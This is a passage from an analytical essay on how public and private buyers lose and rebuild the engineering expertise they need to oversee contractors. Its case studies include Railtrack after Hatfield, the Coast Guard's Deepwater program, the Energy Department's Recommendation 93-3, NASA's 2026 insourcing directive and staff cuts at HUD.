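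The manager might choose weak outside engineers. But they would score little better than her contract managers, which would warn her that something was wrong with the engineers or the test. A poorly written test is also more likely to give a buyer false reassurance than a false alarm, because a weak author tends to plant easy faults. A good score is therefore weak evidence of competence unless the buyer knows how hard the test was, but reviewers who fail even an easy test clearly have a problem.

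Tests that use planted faults cannot cover kinds of fault that nobody has thought of. The best a buyer can do is add each new kind to later tests after it causes trouble somewhere.

A test is much easier to write before the experts leave. They can choose the faults, decide the right answers and take a version of the test themselves, giving the buyer a baseline for later scores. A buyer that waits until the experts have gone can still measure how good its reviewers are, but it will have to guess how much better its reviewers used to be.

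## Agencies that recognized lost expertise and rebuilt it

A buyer that has never tested its reviewers needs some other sign that they have got worse. Agencies that later rebuilt their expertise usually got that sign from an accident, a failed product or an outsider. Often someone inside the agency had already noticed the problem.

### Railtrack and the rail at Hatfield

In April 1994 a new company, Railtrack, took over Britain's railway tracks and signals from the state-owned British Rail. The government sold Railtrack to shareholders two years later. British Rail had maintained the track with its own workers, but the government moved them into separate companies and sold those companies too. Railtrack therefore paid contractors to maintain its track. It had few engineers who understood how rails wear out, and no complete register of the condition of its equipment.

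On October 17, 2000, an express train derailed near Hatfield at about 115 mph, killing four people. A rail had broken into more than 300 pieces because of gauge corner cracking, in which the pressure of passing wheels starts small cracks at the inner edge of the rail's surface.

The derailment itself is poor evidence of lost skill, because Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known for months that the rail was in bad condition. New rails had been lying beside the track since the spring, but nobody had imposed a lower speed limit while the repair was pending. The Rail Regulator had also pressed Railtrack the year before about the number of broken rails on its network.

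The loss of expertise became obvious in the following weeks. Railtrack could not work out where else the same cracks might break a rail, so it imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions, which disrupted trains across the country for months. Engineers who could tell dangerous cracks from harmless ones would probably have needed far fewer restrictions. The costs and compensation came to £733 million and turned a profit into a loss of £534 million.

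After an accident, a buyer has to answer a specific technical question quickly and finds out whether it can. It can also ask itself such a question before any accident. In 1999, for example, Railtrack's directors could have asked for a list of the 50 most dangerous rails on the network and the reasons for choosing them.

Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001, and a not-for-profit company, Network Rail, replaced it a year later. By then a second derailment, at Potters Bar in May 2002, had killed seven people. Faulty points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, caused the derailment, and a contractor had been responsible for maintaining them. Network Rail began by taking over maintenance around Reading, partly to learn what the work involved and cost. In October 2003 it announced that it would do all the maintenance itself, and by the following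 summer more than 15,000 workers had moved to Network Rail. Contractors continued to replace worn-out track.

Network Rail's count of broken rails fell from more than 900 in 1998–99 to fewer than 200 a year by the late 2000s. But it had already fallen below 400 in 2003–04, before the company had finished bringing maintenance in-house, so new rails, grinding and better inspection equipment probably account for much of the drop. The count is also a poor measure of how many defects an inspector would find in a given stretch of track.

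Employing the inspectors did not guarantee that inspections took place, either. In February 2007 another faulty set of points derailed a train at Grayrigg in northern England, killing one passenger. Network Rail's own staff had missed a scheduled inspection there five days earlier.

### The Coast Guard's Deepwater fleet

The US Coast Guard used to buy each class of ship or aircraft separately. Its Deepwater program was a 25-year plan to replace most of the ships and aircraft it uses far from shore. In June 2002, the Coast Guard hired one company, Integrated Coast Guard Systems, to design the fleet, buy the parts and make them work together. The company, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, was to act as the integrator, a role nobody performed properly on HealthCare.gov.

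Brown, Potoski and Van Slyke (2008) explain in *The Challenge of Contracting for Large Complex Projects* that buying everything together appealed to the Coast Guard because it promised to save money and the integrator had technical skills that the Coast Guard lacked. The danger was that once the Coast Guard had signed, it had no other realistic supplier and limited information about cost and quality.

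The first serious sign of trouble came in September 2004, when the hull of an old patrol boat buckled at sea. It was the first boat the contractor had lengthened from 110 to 123 feet. The Coast Guard stopped the conversions after eight boats and withdrew all eight from service in November 2006, having spent nearly $100 million on them.

The Coast Guard's own engineers had meanwhile found a different problem. In March 2004 its chief engineer objected in writing to the structural design of the National Security Cutter, the program's largest ship, because of doubts about how long the hull would last. Construction went ahead anyway. The Coast Guard still had people who could judge a hull, but it had given them too little say over the contractor's design. This fits the explanation that warnings were ignored much better than the explanation that skill was lost.

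In April 2007 the head of the Coast Guard, Admiral Thad Allen, announced that the service would take over as integrator, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on contractors to do the government's work. This was almost five years after the contract and two and a half after the first hull buckled. The timing was partly due to the contract itself, which, as Brown and colleagues point out, the Coast Guard had designed so that it could reassess the arrangement after five years and leave. Supporters of the do-without view can fairly call this good contracting, because a buyer committed for all 25 years would have found it much harder to act on what it had learned.

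Nobody measured whether the Coast Guard got better at finding faults, but its cost estimates became more accurate, or at least higher. GAO reported in 2009 that as Coast Guard staff worked out their own figures, the expected cost of Deepwater rose about $2.1 billion above the planned $24.2 billion. GAO attributed the increase to the Coast Guard's better understanding of what it was buying, though a critic could have taken it as a sign that the program was going worse under government management.

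Any buyer that rebuilds its expertise should expect something similar. If the buyer in the earlier example hires good engineers again, they will find 16 faulty deliveries a year instead of 4. The contractor will seem to have become four times as careless, so the figures can mislead the buyer as they did when it lost its expertise. A manager who paid for the engineers will have to explain why the figures got worse.

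### The Energy Department and Recommendation 93-3

Like its predecessors, the US Energy Department has always relied on contractors to run its nuclear weapons plants. In the late 1980s, safety problems forced it to shut down several of them. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small independent agency whose members must be experts in nuclear safety. The board inspects the department's weapons sites and can make formal recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject.

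The board issued Recommendation 93-3 on June 1, 1993. Its members considered the department's shortage of technically qualified people the most important and far-reaching safety problem at the weapons sites, and they had seen it in review after review. Department staff were supposed to direct and check the contractors, but too many had neither the education nor the experience to do so.

Unlike Railtrack, the department had not recently caused deaths through a fault it should have understood. It learned of its weakness because qualified outsiders worked alongside its staff for several years and could judge how much the staff knew. The department found out about four years after the board began work, although the weakness was much older. It is hard to say when the department lost the expertise, or whether it ever had enough.

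The department accepted the recommendation. It wrote technical standards for safety oversight jobs and required the people in them to show that they met the standards. Congress let the department hire up to 200 scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules. The board closed the recommendation in 1999.

These measures produced a record of how many people had qualified, which is more informative than a head count because each person had to be examined. But the department had to keep qualifying its staff after 1999. In 2004 the board issued another recommendation on oversight, citing the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, because it feared that the department was about to rely more on its contractors' own checks. By August 2026 officials in the department's cleanup office were telling GAO that they lacked staff and expertise.

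### NASA's directive of February 2026

Outside reviewers have repeatedly warned NASA about its dependence on contractors, from McDonald's team in 2000 to the Columbia investigators in 2003. A committee led by Norman Augustine, the former head of Lockheed Martin, did so again in 2024. NASA's engineers were getting fewer chances "to get their hands dirty" and spending more of their time managing contractors, according to Physics World's *NASA suffering from ageing infrastructure and inefficient management practices, finds report*.

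In a few months of 2025, NASA lost about 4,000 of its 17,500 civil servants, or 23 percent, when they accepted offers to resign or retire early, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026).

Jared Isaacman issued a directive to reverse the decline on February 6, 2026, 50 days after becoming NASA administrator. He wrote that the agency had come to depend on outside companies for core engineering, operations and manufacturing, and that this had weakened its own capabilities and made its programs riskier. The directive attributes the problem to limits on hiring civil servants and to the belief that outsourcing would be more flexible. It does not mention the 4,000 people who had just left, though several readers brought them up in anonymous comments under NASA Watch's *NASA Announces A New Directive*. Some self-described former staff of the Goddard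 Space Flight Center wrote that managers had pressed people to leave, and one added that they would like to come back.

Isaacman gave NASA's centers 30 days to list the expertise they had outsourced or lacked and to propose which jobs should become civil service posts. Other offices had 60 days to plan how to convert the jobs, hire faster and improve training. NASA's procurement office was to put a right to repair into future contracts, so the agency would receive the drawings, software and documents it needs to fix or make parts itself.

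The procurement office was also to remove a clause from some existing contracts. When a supplier delivered hardware that did not meet the specification and NASA made a replacement, the clause required NASA to send the replacement to that supplier for inspection. This implies that NASA's staff could still recognize a bad part and make a good one. They lacked authority in those cases, and restoring it through a new contract takes much less time than training an engineer.

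A center can list the jobs that contractors now do more easily than the expertise it is missing, because it may no longer know that it needs a skill it lost 20 years ago. Centers also had a reason to ask for as many posts as they could get. An outside team could have planted faults to find where reviews were weakest, but the directive did not call for this.

It is not obvious what finally persuaded NASA to act. Isaacman credited visits to every center, a dozen town halls and thousands of written submissions from staff. People at NASA were presumably also thinking about the Starliner investigation, which the agency published 13 days later. Isaacman made the case largely in terms of money, saying in a video for staff that about 75 percent of NASA's workforce were contractors and that the arrangement wasted nearly $1.4 billion a year. An argument about overhead can persuade officials who would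 not be moved by a warning that reviewers might miss more faults.

### NASA's progress since the directive

NASA set out to rebuild its expertise by converting contractors to employees and recruiting from industry. In March, Isaacman announced NASA Force, which brings in engineers and software specialists for about two years. He wanted to add "thousands of people" through these appointments and the conversions combined, SpacePolicyOnline reported in *Isaacman's "NASA Force" Envisions Term-Limited Industry Positions in NASA* (2026).

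People on two-year terms can bring knowledge that NASA has lost, but NASA loses it again when they leave unless they have passed it on. If NASA hires the same number each year, those serving at any given time will have been there for one year on average. Cohen and Levinthal argued that newcomers need time to learn an organization's particular needs. Many of these recruits will be about to leave by the time they have learned those needs.

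Goddard won approval for its first set of conversions by May 5, three months after the directive. NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026) reprints the acting director's message announcing that they would begin at the Katherine Johnson facility in West Virginia. That was a sensible place to start if the aim was better oversight, because the facility's whole job is to check NASA's mission software independently of the people who write it. NASA advertised the posts, and the contractors had to apply for them.

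Other contractors who became civil servants early on run equipment. NASA's *Contractor to Civil Servant* (2026) profiles Kenny Heckle, who leads mechanical operations at a test facility at the Kennedy Space Center and was among the first to be sworn in. NASA also profiled Ray Williams, a test support supervisor at the Stennis Space Center. In August, Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, swore in 180 new civil servants at the Ames Research Center in California, many of whom had worked on NASA's missions for years. NASA would need about 22 groups of that size to match the number of people who left in 2025.

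Converting contractors to civil servants leaves a project's expertise unchanged but can improve NASA's oversight of suppliers. Suppose a team has 10 civil servants and 30 contractors, and NASA converts 10 of the contractors. NASA can now assign 20 people to question a supplier's work, none of whom has an employer whose profits depend on the answer. The converted staff's knowledge also stays at NASA if it later changes contractors. Whether oversight improves depends on whether NASA has them review other people's work or only continue their old jobs.

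By September, Isaacman said NASA's staff were much more involved with suppliers. In a message that Cowing (2026) reprinted in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*, he described them visiting subcontractors to get late valves and other parts back on schedule, making some components themselves and helping the rocket company Blue Origin investigate a failure. Such work will teach engineers a good deal about how the parts are made. But they were there mainly to speed up deliveries, and pressure to launch had contributed to NASA's mistakes with Starliner.

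On November 18 Amit Kshatriya launched NASA Builds, a program to get NASA's ten centers to work as one producer of hardware. In his announcement, published in *Amit Kshatriya* (Cowing, 2026), he recalled that government engineers at the Langley Research Center designed the Mercury spacecraft and built early test versions before industry made the capsules that flew. He said this taught them to be a "demanding and capable customer". David Bell made much the same argument to Congress in 1962, while the Mercury flights were still under way. The argument rests on experience, since nobody compared the problems those engineers caught with what others would have caught.

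While NASA was rebuilding in some places, it was losing people and equipment in others. In November 2025, the union for engineers and scientists at Goddard Space Flight Center reported that the center had closed more than a third of its buildings, including about 100 laboratories (Physics World, *NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center hit by significant downsizing*). Goddard's leaders denied that it had lost capabilities, while the union compiled a paper documenting the losses (Greenbelt News Review, *GSFC Leaders Deny Lost Capabilities While Union Attempts to Document*). The relocations continued into 2026, and employees said the abrupt moves had left them without equipment and colleagues they needed to build sophisticated spacecraft (Eisner, 2026, *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*).

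Both sides of the disagreement at Goddard had interests to protect, and a list of closed laboratories is not enough to show who was right. Managers could have resolved much of the disagreement by asking the remaining staff to carry out a few of the tests the closed laboratories used to do.

Orion, the capsule for the Artemis Moon missions, lost 10 percent of its civil servants and had trouble refilling key positions, according to NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon*. In its 2026 review of NASA's major projects, GAO found that two Artemis projects had reported risks likely to delay them, but that most major projects got through 2025 without a significant delay.

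That is mildly reassuring, but schedules are a poor guide so soon after the departures. NOTUS also reports that a mission to study the atmosphere of Venus lost so many managers and engineers that it canceled some of its risk-reduction work. Canceling such work can save time at first because engineers find fewer problems to fix, but the problems they would have found remain. The mission has since tried to restore its staff, so someone on it clearly noticed the loss.

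### The housing department's missing answer

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development also lost expertise quickly, but it has not publicly acknowledged a problem. GAO reported in October 2026 that the department had cut its staff by 29 percent in 2025 and ended 144 contracts, about 27 of them for information technology. Bracken (2026) reports in *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* that the department did not respond to GAO's requests for information during an audit that lasted more than a year.

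GAO instead turned to outside organizations that depend on the department. Almost all of the 20 it heard from described reduced services, delays or disruption. One local housing agency's new director could not get into the department's payment system for three months because it took that long to find an employee who could grant access. The housing agency paid salaries and bills from its reserves and could not pay some of its contractors.

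This shows a loss of service more clearly than a loss of oversight. The local agency noticed at once because it did not get something it needed. If the department had also become worse at checking its software suppliers, no outside organization would have been watching for the faults it missed. The payment system example may not involve much skill either, since the missing employee was one with the right permissions.

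HUD's own lawyers drafted a memo warning that staff departures could delay mortgage operations and raise the risk of fraud and lawsuits, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD memo reportedly warns of staff cut impact on mortgages*. They wrote it as the department prepared for a GAO audit.

A spokesperson replied to Bracken that the department was committed to efficiency and had reduced its backlog of civil rights and fair housing cases by 46 percent. If so, people who had been waiting benefited, but staff can shrink a backlog by closing cases faster than new ones arrive, even if they investigate them badly. GAO could not judge the department's new technology projects, which include software to review how grant recipients spend their money, because it was too early and the department had provided no information.

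### What made the loss visible

| Buyer | What it lacked, and since when | What revealed it | Time before it acted | What it rebuilt | Did anyone measure the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railtrack and Network Rail | Knowledge of its own rails, from 1994 | A fatal derailment in 2000 and the confusion afterward | About nine years | Its own maintenance workforce, by 2004 | Partly. Broken rails fell, but mostly before the change was complete. |
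| US Coast Guard | Control over design and integration, from 2002 | Buckled hulls, then public criticism | Almost five years | The integrator's role, from 2007 | Partly. Its cost estimates rose as it learned more. |
| US Energy Department | Qualified staff to oversee weapons sites, for decades | An expert outside board in 1993 | Decades | Qualification standards and special hiring | Only qualifications, not faults found |
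| NASA | In-house engineering, from the 1990s, and about 4,000 staff in 2025 | A new administrator's review, after many outside warnings | About 30 years, or one year after the 2025 departures | Converted posts and two-year appointments, still under way | Not yet |
| US housing department | 29 percent of its staff, in 2025 | Complaints from outside groups to GAO | It has not acknowledged a loss | No known program | No |

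An outsider or a failure played a part in every case. The Energy Department came closest to rebuilding without a failure, but Congress had created the board because the weapons plants were already in trouble. NASA came closest to recognizing the problem by itself, but the person who acted had arrived only 50 days earlier, and the agency had already had decades of outside reports, two lost Shuttles and a bad Starliner flight.

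The Coast Guard's chief engineer, the housing department's lawyers and many of NASA's employees saw at least part of the loss of expertise. Accidents and outsiders mostly changed what the people in charge were willing to do, which favors the ignored-warnings explanation. Railtrack is the best example of the lost-skill explanation, because its managers apparently discovered only after Hatfield how little they knew about the rest of their track.

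How fast the experts leave probably matters as well. The Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research agency, hurriedly cut its staff and contracts, then had to rehire researchers and restore contracts. Newhouse (2026) reports this in *Rehired researchers, restored contracts*, citing a GAO review published this month. An agency that loses its researchers all at once soon notices that work is not getting done, and it can still easily find the people who used to do it. Railtrack and NASA lost much of their expertise over years, while contractors kept the work going.

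Even when staff cuts are sudden, their effect on oversight can be hard to see. The Federal Emergency Management Agency lost about 17 percent of its workforce in fiscal year 2025 without assessing how this would affect its disaster response, according to Government Executive's *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (2026). Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's recent civilian cuts reached the agencies that manage and audit its contracts. It may take years to learn how many more overcharges and defects the remaining staff miss.

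The table also leaves out two kinds of buyer. Some never noticed that they had lost their expertise, so they had no recognition to report. Others may have noticed early, hired a few engineers and avoided any trouble, so no inquiry or newspaper had reason to mention them. This second group would be the real exceptions to the pattern. British nuclear sites might be a good place to look for them, because a licensee has to assess a staff cut before making it, and its files should show which cuts it proposed and then dropped.
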